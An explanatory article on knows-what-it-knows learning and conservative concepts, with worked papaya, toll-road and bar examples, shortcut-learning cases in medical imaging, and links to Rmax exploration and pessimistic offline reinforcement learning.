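# Knows-what-it-knows learning and conservative concept boundaries

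## Why would a learning system need to say "I don't know"?

Knows-what-it-knows (KWIK) learning is a type of machine learning in which a program answers a question only when the examples it has received so far determine the answer. Otherwise it abstains and flags the case as undecided, so that a person or another trusted source can supply the answer. An abstention is usually written ⊥. Most classifiers cannot abstain. One trained only on pictures of cats and dogs will label a picture of a tractor "cat" or "dog", sometimes with great confidence.

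A related idea for systems that make things or choose plans is the conservative concept, a simple rule that fits the known examples of a category and accepts as little else as possible. The hope is that a system told to make a sandwich will then make an ordinary one, not something strange and harmful that technically meets the definition.

Two AI safety research agendas from 2016 took up these ideas. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) listed five practical problems behind accidents with machine learning, one of which was how a system could recognise that it had left the kind of environment it was trained in. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the long-run risks of AI, published the other agenda. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) listed eight topics, two of which were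 ambiguous cases and conservative concepts. Taylor and colleagues had far more capable systems in mind, and they wanted a stricter guarantee that after some period the system would make no significant mistakes at all.

### Rules that fit the data

The textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) introduces the subject with the problem of judging from a papaya's colour and softness whether it will taste good. With two yes-or-no features (orange or green, soft or hard), the problem is small enough to do by hand. Suppose the learner considers only rules that join features with "and", such as "orange", "soft" or "green and soft", plus the empty rule that calls every papaya tasty. This set of rules is its hypothesis class. Each feature can appear in a rule, appear negated, or be left out, so d features give 3^d rules (a count also used in University of Washington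 course slides), and two features give nine.

Now someone tastes two papayas. The orange soft one is good and the green hard one is not. Six of the nine rules get at least one of these wrong, which leaves "orange", "soft" and "orange and soft". These surviving rules make up the version space. All three accept another orange soft papaya and reject another green hard one. But "orange" accepts an orange hard papaya and the other two reject it, and the tastings so far can't settle which is right. This is an inductive ambiguity, a case where rules that fit the training data equally well disagree. If the learner abstains here and a taster reports that the papaya was good, only "orange" survives and the learner never needs to abstain again.

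That good outcome depends on the true rule being in the hypothesis class, an assumption called realizability. Suppose papayas are good when they are orange *or* soft, which no "and" rule can express. The learner arrives at "orange" as before, then meets a green soft papaya and rejects it. All the rules left in the version space agree on this, so the learner gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining.

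The assumption is hard to satisfy outside toy problems. *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, the text of a 2016 MIRI talk, points out that a learner's hypotheses have to fit inside the learner, and the universe is too large to fit. A very rich hypothesis class helps only up to a point. Amodei and colleagues note that even a learner that considers every possible computer program can, with finite data, choose only among programs up to some length, and the program that describes nature may be longer.

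Ordinary learning theory offers guarantees, but they also assume that the data are i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed). This means each example is drawn independently from one fixed distribution, like papayas pulled at random from a single enormous crate. Lecture slides by Ben David (2024) give the standard result for a finite class H that contains the true rule. If the number of examples m exceeds log(|H|/δ)/ε, then with probability above 1 − δ, any rule in H that fits all the examples has an error rate below ε. For the nine papaya rules, 137 tastings are enough to be 99% sure of an error rate under 5%.

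That guarantee is good enough for a fruit seller, but it falls short for the MIRI agenda in two ways. The bound is an average, so it allows almost one answer in twenty to be wrong and doesn't identify which ones. It also covers only papayas from the same crate. If the seller changes supplier, the new papayas don't resemble the ones used in training, which is called distribution shift, and the guarantee no longer holds.

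Amodei and colleagues want a system whose data in use differs from its training data to perform well often, and to recognise when it is doing badly. Systems tend to lack the second ability. Some of the researchers had seen speech recognisers trained on clean recordings do very poorly on noisy ones while remaining highly confident in the wrong transcriptions. They also give a hypothetical example of a cleaning robot that has never encountered a pet and tries to wash one with soap.

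One common fix assumes that only the mix of inputs changes, while the right answer for any given input stays the same. Statisticians can then give more weight to the training examples that resemble the new setting. But the assumption can't be tested, so a system that relies on it can fail without warning. The weights also become very unstable unless the training distribution p₀ and the new distribution p\* are close.

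### The tank classifier

The standard example of inductive ambiguity is a story, retold by Taylor and colleagues, in which the US Army trained a neural network to distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones. The network did suspiciously well. It had learned to sort the pictures by brightness, because the Soviet tanks were photographed on a sunny day and the American tanks on a cloudy one.

The rules "Soviet tank" and "bright picture" both fit such a training set perfectly, since it contains no Soviet tank under cloud and no American tank in the sun. More photographs of the same kind would not help. Taylor and colleagues want a classifier that detects this ambiguity and asks about it, but only when necessary. It could ask about a sunny picture of an American tank, and a person's label would then eliminate the brightness rule. This works only if both rules are in the hypothesis class. A learner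 limited to brightness rules would ask about pictures of middling brightness, and the answers would only refine the wrong rule. MIRI gives another example, a cat detector whose training pictures show only house cats and dogs. Most people know whether a wild cat counts as a cat, but the pictures leave it open.

The tank incident probably never happened. Taylor and colleagues cite a 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, but the photographs in that version show woods with and without tanks, and there are no Soviet tanks. The Dreyfuses introduce the story as a "legend". Kaufman found in *Detecting Tanks* (2015) that Hubert Dreyfus printed nearly the same passage in a 1992 book without the word "legend", and that neither version gives a source. The essay *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions of the story from several decades. They contradict one another on almost everything,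 including the decade, the kind of tank, and whether the giveaway was cloud, shadow or the way a laboratory developed the film.

The story may have some basis in fact. In an email reproduced on the discussion page *Machine learning and unintended consequences*, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin wrote that it came from him. About half a century earlier, at a talk in Los Angeles on a network that detected tanks, he had suggested from the audience that the network was only distinguishing bright pictures from dim ones. Nobody is known to have confirmed his suggestion. In 1964 Laveen Kanal and Neal Randall published work on recognising tanks in aerial photographs, possibly the work Fredkin heard about, but *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* finds no failure in their paper. Kanal later recalled that the method worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports.

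This type of error does happen, though. The same essay includes a first-hand account from the machine learning researcher Thomas Dietterich, whose students photographed 54 classes of insects in alcohol, one class at a time. Bubbles formed in the alcohol differently on different days. The classifier was surprisingly accurate, but a map of the pixels it relied on showed that it was using the bubbles instead of the insects.

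A better measured case comes from medicine. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained networks on chest X-rays from two hospital systems, the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center and Mount Sinai, and tested them on X-rays from a third, in Indiana. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one (0.5 is guessing). A model trained on X-rays from both systems had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those systems but 0.815 on the Indiana images.

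The reason for the gap is similar to the tank story. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH ones, so sorting by hospital alone, without looking at the lungs, gave an AUC of 0.861. A network could identify the hospital from the image in more than 99.9% of cases from either place. Within a single hospital, where this shortcut doesn't help, the joint model's AUC was only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. Zech and colleagues then built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each site. A roughly tenfold difference between the sites raised the score on images from those sites, but the gain did not carry over to Indiana. They could not rule out that other differences between the hospitals contributed, but this experiment is strong evidence that the shortcut played some part.

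*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reported the same problem in models for detecting COVID-19, which lost half of their predictive performance when tested on X-rays from new hospitals.

People disagree about how serious this problem is. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* argues that the tank story exaggerates the danger. Classifiers usually get worse on a new dataset without becoming useless. In a 2011 comparison by Torralba and Efros, a car detector's score fell from 57% to 36% when it was tested on a different collection of photographs. Such errors also tend to get corrected, since each mistake noticed in use provides a new training example. The essay treats systems with the wrong objective as the more serious problem, because a better algorithm makes them worse. That is a fair point about priorities, but the X-ray result shows that a shortcut can go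 undetected in an ordinary test on held-out images, and a mistake can't be used for training until someone notices it.

### When something goes looking for the odd case

So far, the unfamiliar cases have come up by chance, as when a patient goes to a different hospital and the training data happen not to cover her. The second danger arises when an optimizer chooses the cases. An optimizer is any process that searches many candidates for the one that scores highest.

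Suppose the earlier learner's rule, "orange", is right about every papaya that anyone grows. Nobody paints papayas, so none of the training examples were painted, and a random sample from any market would have confirmed that the rule was excellent. But a program that has to deliver papayas the rule accepts, as cheaply as possible, will paint unripe ones orange, because paint costs less than weeks of sun.

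A low error rate does little to protect against this. Suppose the learned rule wrongly accepts one bad design in every ten thousand candidates. Someone who picks candidates at random will rarely see one of these bad designs, but a search through a million candidates will find about a hundred. If they score higher than the good designs, the search will return a bad one every time.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell described the general form of the worry in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). He observes that a system optimizing over n variables, when its objective depends on only k of them, will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, the solution may be very bad. This usually happens because the variables compete for something. Suppose x and y share a budget, x + y = 10, and the objective is to maximize x alone. The best solution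 is x = 10 and y = 0, because every unit given to y leaves one less for x.

Russell's claim needs the word "often". *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* notes that the claim is not obviously true in general. It is likely to hold when the optimization drives the k variables to values that would not come up naturally, but less clearly when they only need to reach a plausible level. For example, a target of x = 5 leaves y at 5, which is not extreme.

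Where the claim does hold, the result is odd because the system is maximizing. *Edge instantiation* gives the example of a system that maximizes the number of smiling faces and so makes each face as tiny as possible. A random pick from all the things that count as a smile might be surprising, or it might be fine. A maximizer instead picks the highest-scoring solutions, which tend to lie at an extreme edge of what the definition allows, where the examples that people had in mind are scarcest.

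Mishra and colleagues (2017), quoted in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, found a small-scale example of this problem in robotics. They studied planners that use a learned model of how objects move to search for a good sequence of actions. The planners often chose actions unlike any in the training data, where the model was wrong. With the weaker models, plans for pushing an object relied on the object moving before anything touched it, or on the arm passing straight through it. The predicted rewards were good, but the actual rewards were much lower.

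The optimizer can also be an adversary. Taylor and colleagues imagine the Soviets learning about the tank classifier and disguising their tanks to fool it, much as spammers reword their messages to get past a filter. This is a form of distribution shift in which the new cases appear because the classifier gets them wrong.

### Abstaining and narrowing

Abstention is the natural response to the first danger. The learner returns ⊥ on the hard orange papaya, and a mentor, a trusted person or system that can show the right answer, takes over. This only works if a mentor is available. Amodei and colleagues also mention emergencies that leave no time to ask and complicated tasks where it is unclear what to ask.

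Narrowing the concept is meant to reduce the second danger. If the rule for "sandwich" accepts only things well inside the range of known sandwiches, a search for the best-scoring sandwich has fewer strange options to pick from. The rule also rejects some good sandwiches, but MIRI accepts this because it considers rejecting a decent sandwich a much smaller mistake than accepting a toxic one.

Taylor and colleagues suggested that the same method might work for both, with the conservative concept defined as the set of cases that are unambiguously positive. These are all x such that h(x) = 1 for every rule h in the version space V. The concept excludes cases that every rule rejects and cases on which the rules disagree, though a learner with a mentor could ask about the latter. After the first two tastings, V contained "orange", "soft" and "orange and soft", so the conservative concept is the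 orange soft papayas. The painted fruit is orange and hard, so only the rule "orange" accepts it, and the program has to find something else to deliver.

The optimizer might find an unripe papaya that somebody has painted orange and beaten soft. All three rules accept it because no rule in the class tests for ripeness, so the optimizer could deliver it. Adding rules to the hypothesis class can help, since each new rule that fits the data can only shrink the unambiguous set. But if the class contains every possible rule, one of the rules that fit accepts exactly the good papayas already tasted. The learner would then have to abstain on every new papaya, and the program could not deliver any.

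## How does knows-what-it-knows learning work?

The papaya learner had to abstain only a few times before it could answer every question. Knows-what-it-knows learning formally requires that the learner give no wrong answers and abstain only a limited number of times. Li, Littman and Walsh named and defined the framework in *Knows What It Knows* (2008) while working on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Several efficient algorithms in that field already distinguished the parts of an environment they had measured accurately from the parts that needed more data. Li and colleagues wanted to state exactly what a learner needs to make this distinction.

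### The protocol

A run has the following steps.

1. The learner and the environment both receive a hypothesis class H and two small numbers, ε and δ.
2. The environment picks a true rule h\* from H and keeps it hidden.
3. The environment picks an input x and shows it to the learner.
4. The learner returns either an answer or ⊥.
5. If the learner answers, it must be within ε of the correct value y = h\*(x). A single answer outside that margin makes the whole run a failure.
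6. If the learner returns ⊥, it gets to observe y, or a noisy measurement of y. Then the environment picks another input and the process repeats from step 3.

The probability of a failed run must be at most δ. The learner may abstain at most B(ε, δ) times in a run, a limit called the KWIK bound. Ideally B is a polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the parameters that describe H. For example, doubling the number of features n quadruples a bound of n² but squares a bound of 2ⁿ.

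The margin ε matters when the answers are numbers, and δ allows for the chance that noisy observations mislead the learner. With yes-or-no questions and no noise, the learner has to be right every time it answers.

The environment chooses the rule and the inputs adversarially, so the guarantee has to hold for the worst rule in H and the worst order of inputs. This strict condition suits an agent that acts, because its actions affect what it sees next and its inputs are therefore not random draws from a fixed distribution. A guarantee that covers every possible sequence also covers the sequences that the agent brings about itself.

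The abstentions can happen at any time. A learner with a KWIK bound of 8 could answer a million familiar questions correctly and then return its eighth ⊥ when an unfamiliar one comes up.

### Two older models

Li and colleagues describe KWIK as a mixture of two earlier models of learning. One is PAC (probably approximately correct) learning, which Valiant introduced in 1984. The guarantee from 137 papaya tastings was a PAC guarantee. After training on i.i.d. examples, the learner was *probably* (with 99% probability) *approximately* (with less than 5% error) correct about new papayas from the same crate.

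The other is the mistake-bound model, which Littlestone introduced in 1987. An adversary chooses the inputs, and the learner must answer every one. The learner receives the correct answer after each mistake, and the guarantee limits the total number of mistakes.

| Model | Source of the inputs | When the learner sees right answers | What the guarantee limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAC | Random draws from one distribution | During an initial training period | The later error rate |
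| Mistake bound | An adversary | After each mistake | The total number of mistakes |
| KWIK | An adversary | After each abstention | The total number of abstentions, with no wrong answers |

Any KWIK learner can become a mistake-bound learner by guessing whenever it would have abstained, and it then makes at most one mistake per abstention it would have made. Converting a mistake-bound learner into a KWIK learner can require exponentially more abstentions than the original learner made mistakes, because a mistake-bound learner can learn from a wrong guess, while a KWIK learner is not allowed to guess.

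*Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) describes the difference in terms of penalties. KWIK assigns an infinite penalty to a wrong answer and a finite penalty to an abstention, so a learner that is 99.9% sure of the answer to a noise-free question should still abstain. Other models permit a fixed number of mistakes, which puts them between KWIK and ordinary online learning, as *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) notes.

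### The cheapest route

Li and colleagues illustrate the advantage of knowing what is unknown with an agent that repeatedly makes the same journey and wants the cheapest route. The agent's map labels each road segment with a vector of three numbers. A segment's toll is the dot product of its vector with a weight vector w, found by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. The true weights are w = [1, 2, 0], so a segment marked [1, 1, 1] costs 1 + 2 + 0 = 3. The agent doesn't know the weights, but it sees each toll as it pays it.

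All three routes include four [1, 1, 1] segments, which cost 12 in total. They differ in their remaining segments.

| Route | Remaining segments | True cost | Regression's estimate after one trip | What the first trip proves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | [0, 0, 1] twice | 12 | 14 | Nothing definite |
| Middle | [1, 0, 0] | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Bottom | [0, 1, 1] and [0, 0, 0] | 14 | 14 | 14 |

(The paper gives 15 for the bottom route in one place and 14 in another, but the segments add up to 14.)

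Suppose the agent starts with the middle route because it has the fewest segments. It learns that [1, 1, 1] costs 3 and [1, 0, 0] costs 1. Ordinary regression looks for weights that fit these tolls, and [1, 1, 1] is a natural choice. With those weights, the top and bottom routes both seem to cost 14, so the agent takes the middle route again. Its predictions for that route are perfect, so it never sees an error that would lead it to change the weights. It pays 13 on every trip, although a route costing 12 is available.

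A KWIK learner instead works out which tolls follow from the ones it has already paid. The vector [0, 1, 1] is [1, 1, 1] minus [1, 0, 0], so its toll must be 3 − 1 = 2 whatever the weights are, and so the total for the bottom route is 14. But no combination of the observed vectors gives [0, 0, 1], so the learner returns ⊥ for that segment.

The version space is the set of weights that fit the first trip, which are [1, 2 − t, t] for any number t. The bottom route costs 14 for every value of t, while the top route costs 12 + 2t. Regression gave t = 1, but t = 0 fits the data equally well.

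The agent provisionally assumes that the unknown toll is zero, which makes the top route look cheapest, and tries it on the second trip. The toll really is zero. Now the agent can solve for w, calculate every toll on the map and take the top route from then on.

The same argument works with vectors of any length d. Each trip either follows a cheapest route or reveals the toll for a vector that is linearly independent of all the earlier ones. At most d vectors can be linearly independent, so the agent takes a suboptimal route at most d times. In this example, the limit is three, and the agent took one suboptimal route.

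### Counting abstentions

The simplest KWIK algorithm is memorization. The learner returns ⊥ the first time it sees an input, stores the answer it is then shown, and repeats that answer whenever the same input comes back. The algorithm's KWIK bound is the number of possible inputs, |X|. It works for any noise-free problem with finitely many inputs, but the learner never generalizes.

The enumeration algorithm does generalize. Like the papaya learner, it answers only when all the surviving rules agree. Its KWIK bound is |H| − 1.

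Suppose that the true rule is in H and there is no noise. The true rule fits every observation, so the learner never removes it. When all the surviving rules agree, their answer is therefore correct. When the learner abstains, at least two surviving rules give different answers, so at least one of them is wrong, and the learner removes it after seeing the right answer. Every abstention therefore shrinks the version space by at least one rule. The version space starts with |H| rules, and the learner stops abstaining once only one is left, so it can abstain at most |H| − 1 times.

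With the nine papaya rules, the learner can abstain at most eight times. It abstained only three times (on the orange soft papaya, the green hard one and the orange hard one), because some tastings eliminated several rules at once.

Li and colleagues give the example of a bar with n regular customers. One of them is an instigator, and a fight breaks out whenever he is there, unless another customer, the peacemaker, is there too. The learner sees who is in the bar and has to predict whether there will be a fight. Memorization may require an abstention for each of the 2ⁿ possible groups of customers. Enumeration needs only one rule for each of the n(n − 1) possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker, so the learner abstains fewer than n(n − 1) times. With 20 customers, memorization may require 1,048,576 abstentions, while enumeration requires fewer than 380.

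In a bar with only three customers, Ann, Bob and Cal, there are six possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker. At first the learner can predict the outcome for only two of the eight possible groups, the empty bar and the full one, which are peaceful whichever pair is correct. Then Ann and Bob come in without Cal. The learner abstains, and a fight breaks out. Cal must be the peacemaker, and the instigator is either Ann or Bob. The learner can now predict six of the eight groups correctly, although it still can't identify the instigator. It has to abstain only if Ann or Bob comes in alone, and the outcome of one such evening will show which of them is the instigator.

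The proof assumes that the true rule is in H (realizability). Li and colleagues require the limit on abstentions to hold even when the true rule is outside H, but the answers may then be wrong. Sometimes the learner can detect the problem, because it sees an answer that none of its surviving rules predicted and the version space becomes empty. This can't happen with yes-or-no questions, because the learner sees a right answer only after some of its rules have predicted "yes" and others "no", so at least one rule always survives. The papaya learner that rejected a good green soft papaya therefore could not discover that its hypothesis class was too small.

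Knows-what-it-knows learning can sometimes work with an infinite class. Suppose a learner has to predict how far each given location on a flat map is from a hidden point. The point could be in infinitely many places, but three abstentions are enough. After the first, the learner is told the distance from one location, so the hidden point must be somewhere on a circle. A second distance gives another circle, which usually crosses the first at two points. The learner can then answer for any location on the line through the first two locations, because each location on that line is equally far from both candidates. A third distance, from a location off that line, identifies the hidden point.

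This example also shows how a KWIK learner copes with an adversary. The environment could keep choosing locations on the line so that the learner never finds the hidden point, but the learner can answer all of those questions correctly without using up any abstentions.

### Noisy observations

So far, one observation has been enough to rule out a wrong hypothesis, but this no longer works when observations are noisy. The simplest case is a biased coin with an unknown probability p of landing heads. The learner has to estimate p to within ε, but it sees only one flip each time it abstains.

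The coin-learning algorithm abstains until it has enough flips and then answers with the fraction that were heads. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of independent observations is likely to be from the true value, gives the number of flips needed:

B(ε, δ) = (1/(2ε²)) ln(2/δ)

To estimate p to within 0.05 with 99% confidence, the learner needs about 1,060 flips. That number grows much faster with precision than with confidence. Narrowing the margin to 0.01 raises it to about 26,500, while cutting the failure probability from 1% to 0.01% at the original margin raises it to only about 1,980.

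Noise has a larger effect on linear problems such as the tolls. Without noise, a learner with d unknown weights needs to abstain at most d times. Strehl and Littman found an algorithm for the noisy version, and Li and colleagues give its KWIK bound as roughly d³/ε⁴, ignoring logarithmic factors. Doubling the number of weights multiplies the bound by about eight, and halving the margin ε multiplies it by about sixteen.

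This algorithm fits the weights by least squares but answers only when its data support the estimate for that particular input. It checks how many earlier inputs it has and how close they are to the new one, and whether those inputs are suitable for a least-squares estimate at that point. If either check fails, it abstains and collects another noisy observation. In 2008, no general method existed for converting a noise-free KWIK learner into one that handles noise. Li and colleagues listed this as an open problem and had no bound for a noisy version of the hidden-point problem.

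### Building larger learners from smaller ones

KWIK learners can be combined without losing their guarantees, which is useful when it is unclear what kind of rule applies. The union algorithm runs k learners, each with its own hypothesis class, and assumes that the true rule is in at least one of these classes. It abstains if any remaining learner abstains or if two of them disagree. It then gives the right answer to the learners that abstained and permanently removes any that answered wrongly.

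For noise-free problems, the KWIK bound of the union is the sum of the individual bounds plus k − 1. (The paper's formula has 1 − k, but its proof gives k − 1.) Abstentions by the individual learners cause at most as many abstentions of the union as the sum of their bounds. Every other abstention comes from a disagreement between learners, which can happen at most k − 1 times because each disagreement removes at least one learner.

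Suppose one learner assumes the outputs are the inputs' distances from a hidden point on a number line, and another assumes the data lie on a straight line. Each has a KWIK bound of 2, so their union has a bound of 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 abstentions. Both learners abstain on the first two inputs, 2 and 8, then receive the answers, 2 and 4. The distance learner infers that the hidden point is at 4, and the straight-line learner infers that the slope is 1/3. For the next input, 1, the distance learner predicts 3 and the straight-line learner predicts 5/3, so the union abstains. The right answer is 3, so the union removes the straight-line learner. The union abstained three times instead of five because each of the first two answers gave both learners information.

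With noisy observations, one wrong prediction doesn't prove that a learner has the wrong rule. The noisy union algorithm therefore adds up each learner's squared errors on the inputs where the learners disagree. It removes a learner only after enough disagreements to make the comparison reliable. For two learners, the number of disagreements needed grows in proportion to (1/ε²) ln(1/δ), the same rate as for the coin.

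Other ways of combining learners divide the work among them. The input-partition algorithm gives each learner its own set of inputs, and the cross-product algorithm gives each its own component of a larger answer. If any component is unknown, the cross-product algorithm abstains on the whole answer. Li and colleagues rebuilt an existing reinforcement learning algorithm from four layers of learners, with coin learners at the bottom and a noisy union at the top. The union identified which features of the environment affected which others.

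### Exploring the unknown

Reinforcement learning usually models an environment as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has states, actions, a reward for each action in each state, and probabilities for which state comes next. If those probabilities are unknown, an agent can treat each combination of state, action and next state as a biased coin.

The input-partition algorithm can learn all n²m of these coins in an environment with n states and m actions. With ten states and four actions, there are 400 coins. To get every probability within 0.05, with a 1% chance of any failure, the algorithm needs up to about 2,260 observations of each coin. Each move provides an observation for all ten possible next states, so the algorithm needs up to about 90,000 moves. This total grows polynomially, but it is still large for such a small environment.

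The agent must also decide where to collect this experience. *R-MAX* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) proposed an algorithm, usually written Rmax, that initially assumes every action in every state earns the largest possible reward. It plans the best course of action under this assumption, follows that plan and updates its model with what it observes. In KWIK terms, ⊥ marks an action as unknown, and the agent plans as if that action leads to the best possible outcome.

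This optimism makes exploration efficient whether or not a plan includes unknown actions. If the plan uses only known actions, the model is accurate for them, and the alternatives looked no better even with optimistic values for everything unknown, so the plan must be close to optimal. If the plan includes an unknown action, the agent has a good chance of reaching it and learning something, which can happen only a limited number of times before the action becomes known. More generally, if an agent can KWIK-learn both the rewards and the transitions of an MDP, it can be built to take only a polynomial number of suboptimal steps, with high probability. Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison, in *Blending Autonomous Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning*, credit this result to the 2011 journal version of the KWIK paper, by Li, Littman, Walsh and Alexander Strehl.

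Random exploration has no such guarantee. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning* describes an environment that works like a combination lock. The states form a chain with a reward at the end. In each state, only one action moves the agent forward, and the others send it back to the start. With ten states and four actions, a random sequence of ten actions has a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of reaching the reward. An agent that keeps track of what it has tried only has to learn about 40 combinations of state and action.

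Optimism can still waste a lot of time when the unknown part is hard to learn. Walsh and colleagues tested this in a simulated world where an agent stacks blocks. An action can succeed only when three or four conditions all hold, and even then it succeeds only some of the time. The agent has to learn both the conditions and the success rates.

The experiment compared three agents. A purely KWIK agent always predicted high rewards, so its teacher never stepped in, and it spent an exponentially long time exploring possible conditions. A mistake-bound agent predicted that an action would fail unless it had evidence otherwise. It learned the conditions from one demonstration, but its pessimistic predictions kept it from exploring, and it continued to receive demonstrations to learn the success rates. The third agent used mistake-bound learning for the conditions and KWIK learning for the success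 rates. In 28 of 30 trials, it needed only one demonstration and then explored the rest by itself.

In a second test, a monster moved around a row of five locations. The agent received a 5-point penalty for as long as the monster was alive and earned 2 points for picking a berry. The teacher was an expert at hunting the monster but ignored the berries. The KWIK agent spent most of its time exploring without success, and the mistake-bound agent learned to hunt but rarely learned to pick berries. The combined agent learned both and overtook the mistake-bound agent between the fifth and tenth episodes.

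### Avoiding the unknown

Exploring was low-risk for these agents because a bad step lost them only a few points. The toll roads were also low-risk. If no weight can be negative, the first trip proves that the top route costs at most 16, so trying it risks only 3 more than the middle route. But the guarantee limits only the number of suboptimal steps, regardless of how bad each one is. If an unknown action sends a robot over a cliff, it counts as one suboptimal step, and Rmax would treat that action as the best one available until it had tried it.

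For safety, an agent can use the same signal to avoid the unknown. *MOReL* (2020) does this in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of records and can't collect new data while training. It divides combinations of state and action into known and unknown according to how accurate its learned model is for each. In the model it uses for planning, every unknown combination leads to a permanent HALT state with a penalty of −κ. Rmax can use almost the same construction, but with a permanent state that gives the maximum reward, which makes the agent seek out unknown combinations.

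The general principle is pessimism in the face of uncertainty. As *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) formulates it, the agent chooses the option with the highest value of

estimated reward − α × uncertainty

where α > 0 sets how cautious it is. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1. One option has an average reward of 0.70 over 1,000 trials, and another has an average of 0.90 over three trials. The formula used for the coin gives 95% margins of about 0.04 and 0.78. With α = 1, the pessimistic scores are 0.66 and 0.12, so the agent picks the well-tested option. An optimistic agent would add the margins instead, and with scores of 0.74 and 1.68 it would try the other one.

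This kind of caution also comes with a guarantee. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that an agent that simply trusts its estimates needs records that cover every possible policy (rule for choosing actions). Otherwise it may choose a bad option that did well in a few lucky trials. A pessimistic agent can do about as well as any policy that the records cover well. For a car trained on driving logs, pessimism means avoiding risky manoeuvres that rarely appear in the logs.

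But a pessimistic agent may never find a better option. On the toll roads it would avoid the unknown segments and pay 13 on every trip, just as the regression learner did. It would also never stop abstaining, because the KWIK bound depends on the learner seeing the right answer after each ⊥, and an agent that avoids every unknown road never sees the toll.

If a mentor is available, asking them solves both problems. The agent could ask for the toll on a [0, 0, 1] segment, learn that it is zero, and take the cheapest route on its next trip without any risk. The KWIK bound limits how many questions the mentor has to answer. The limit is at most three for the toll roads, but it can be over a thousand for a single coin when the answers are noisy.

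## What happens to the guarantees when the hypotheses are many or all wrong?

Knows-what-it-knows learning works well only if the hypothesis class is fairly small and contains the true rule. The bar with 20 customers met both conditions, with 380 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker. Richer problems tend to violate them. If papayas have 20 yes-or-no features instead of two, the learner must consider 3²⁰ "and" rules, about 3.5 billion. The enumeration algorithm answers only when all the surviving rules agree, so it might have to abstain on almost all of the 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 kinds of papaya when it first sees them.

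### Why "and" rules cost so much

A cleverer algorithm would not help much. Suppose we consider only the rules that require exactly ten of the 20 features, and the environment shows the learner only papayas with exactly ten features. Each papaya then satisfies only one of these rules, the one that requires the same ten features.

When the learner abstains and hears that the papaya was bad, it can therefore cross off only one rule. There are 184,756 ways to choose ten features from 20, so if every answer is "bad", the learner abstains 184,755 times before a single rule is left. It can't answer sooner because "good" would be wrong under every surviving rule but one, and "bad" would be wrong under that one. Adding shorter or longer rules to the class only creates more disagreement.

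Li and colleagues state a weaker result for these rules, which logicians call conjunctions. They say that a KWIK learner may need Ω(2^(n/2)) abstentions for n features, meaning that the number grows at least as fast as 2^(n/2), which is 1,024 for 20 features. Their bound is correct, but the ten-feature papaya example shows that the number of abstentions a learner may need is far higher.

It rises again if rules can contain negated features, as the original nine papaya rules could. A rule that mentions all 20 features, each plain or negated, accepts exactly one kind of papaya. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum (2010), in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, use these rules, called singletons, as their example of a class that is easy for an ordinary learner but hopeless for a KWIK learner. In the worst case, the KWIK learner abstains on 2ⁿ − 1 inputs before it finds the one the rule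 accepts. With 20 features, that is 1,048,575 abstentions, one fewer than it would need to memorize the answer for every kind of papaya.

A learner that may guess makes at most 21 mistakes learning any "and" rule over the same 20 features. It starts with a list of 40 requirements, one for each feature and one for each feature's negation. No papaya can meet them all, so at first the learner calls every papaya bad. When it is wrong about one, it crosses off every requirement that papaya fails. The first mistake removes 20 requirements, and each later mistake removes at least one more. The true requirements stay on the list because every good papaya meets them.

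These 21 mistakes are all rejections of good papayas. The learner calls a papaya good only if it meets every requirement on the list, which includes all the true ones, so it never accepts a bad papaya. MIRI was willing to tolerate such errors from its sandwich maker. But the learner improves only if someone tastes the papayas it rejected and reports back. If the seller throws them away, the learner can go on rejecting good fruit indefinitely.

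### Allowing a few mistakes

Sayedi and colleagues looked for a compromise between the two kinds of learner. Their learner may make up to k mistakes and abstains as rarely as it can within that limit.

With one mistake allowed, the learner takes a vote among the rules in the version space. If fewer than √|H| rules are in the minority, it answers with the majority; otherwise it abstains. Each abstention removes at least √|H| rules whichever side was right, so the learner abstains at most √|H| times before its first mistake. A mistake means the minority was right, so fewer than √|H| rules remain and the learner can finish with ordinary enumeration. It abstains at most 2√|H| times in total, and adjusting the threshold along the way reduces this bound to about √(2|H|).

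The calculation matches a puzzle about dropping eggs from a building to find the highest floor from which they survive. Someone with only one egg has to start at the bottom and try every floor. A second egg lets them skip several floors at a time and go one by one only after the first egg breaks, so a 100-storey building takes about 14 drops instead of 100. A mistake corresponds to a broken egg. Sayedi and colleagues prove that a learner allowed k mistakes needs to abstain at most (k + 1)|H|^(1/(k+1)) times.

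These formulas give the following limits for "and" rules over 20 features. The first row comes from memorization and the last from the learner with the list of requirements.

| Mistakes allowed | Most abstentions needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,048,576 |
| 1 | about 83,500 |
| 2 | about 4,550 |
| 5 | about 234 |
| 21 | 0 |

So allowing a handful of mistakes removes nearly all of the abstentions. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (Balsubramani, 2015) points out that this improvement requires the learner to see the right answer after every round, not only after an abstention. Whether the exchange is worthwhile also depends on the harm a mistake does, which could range from a slightly sour papaya to a fatal prescription. The algorithm decides when to risk a mistake by counting rules, without taking that harm into account.

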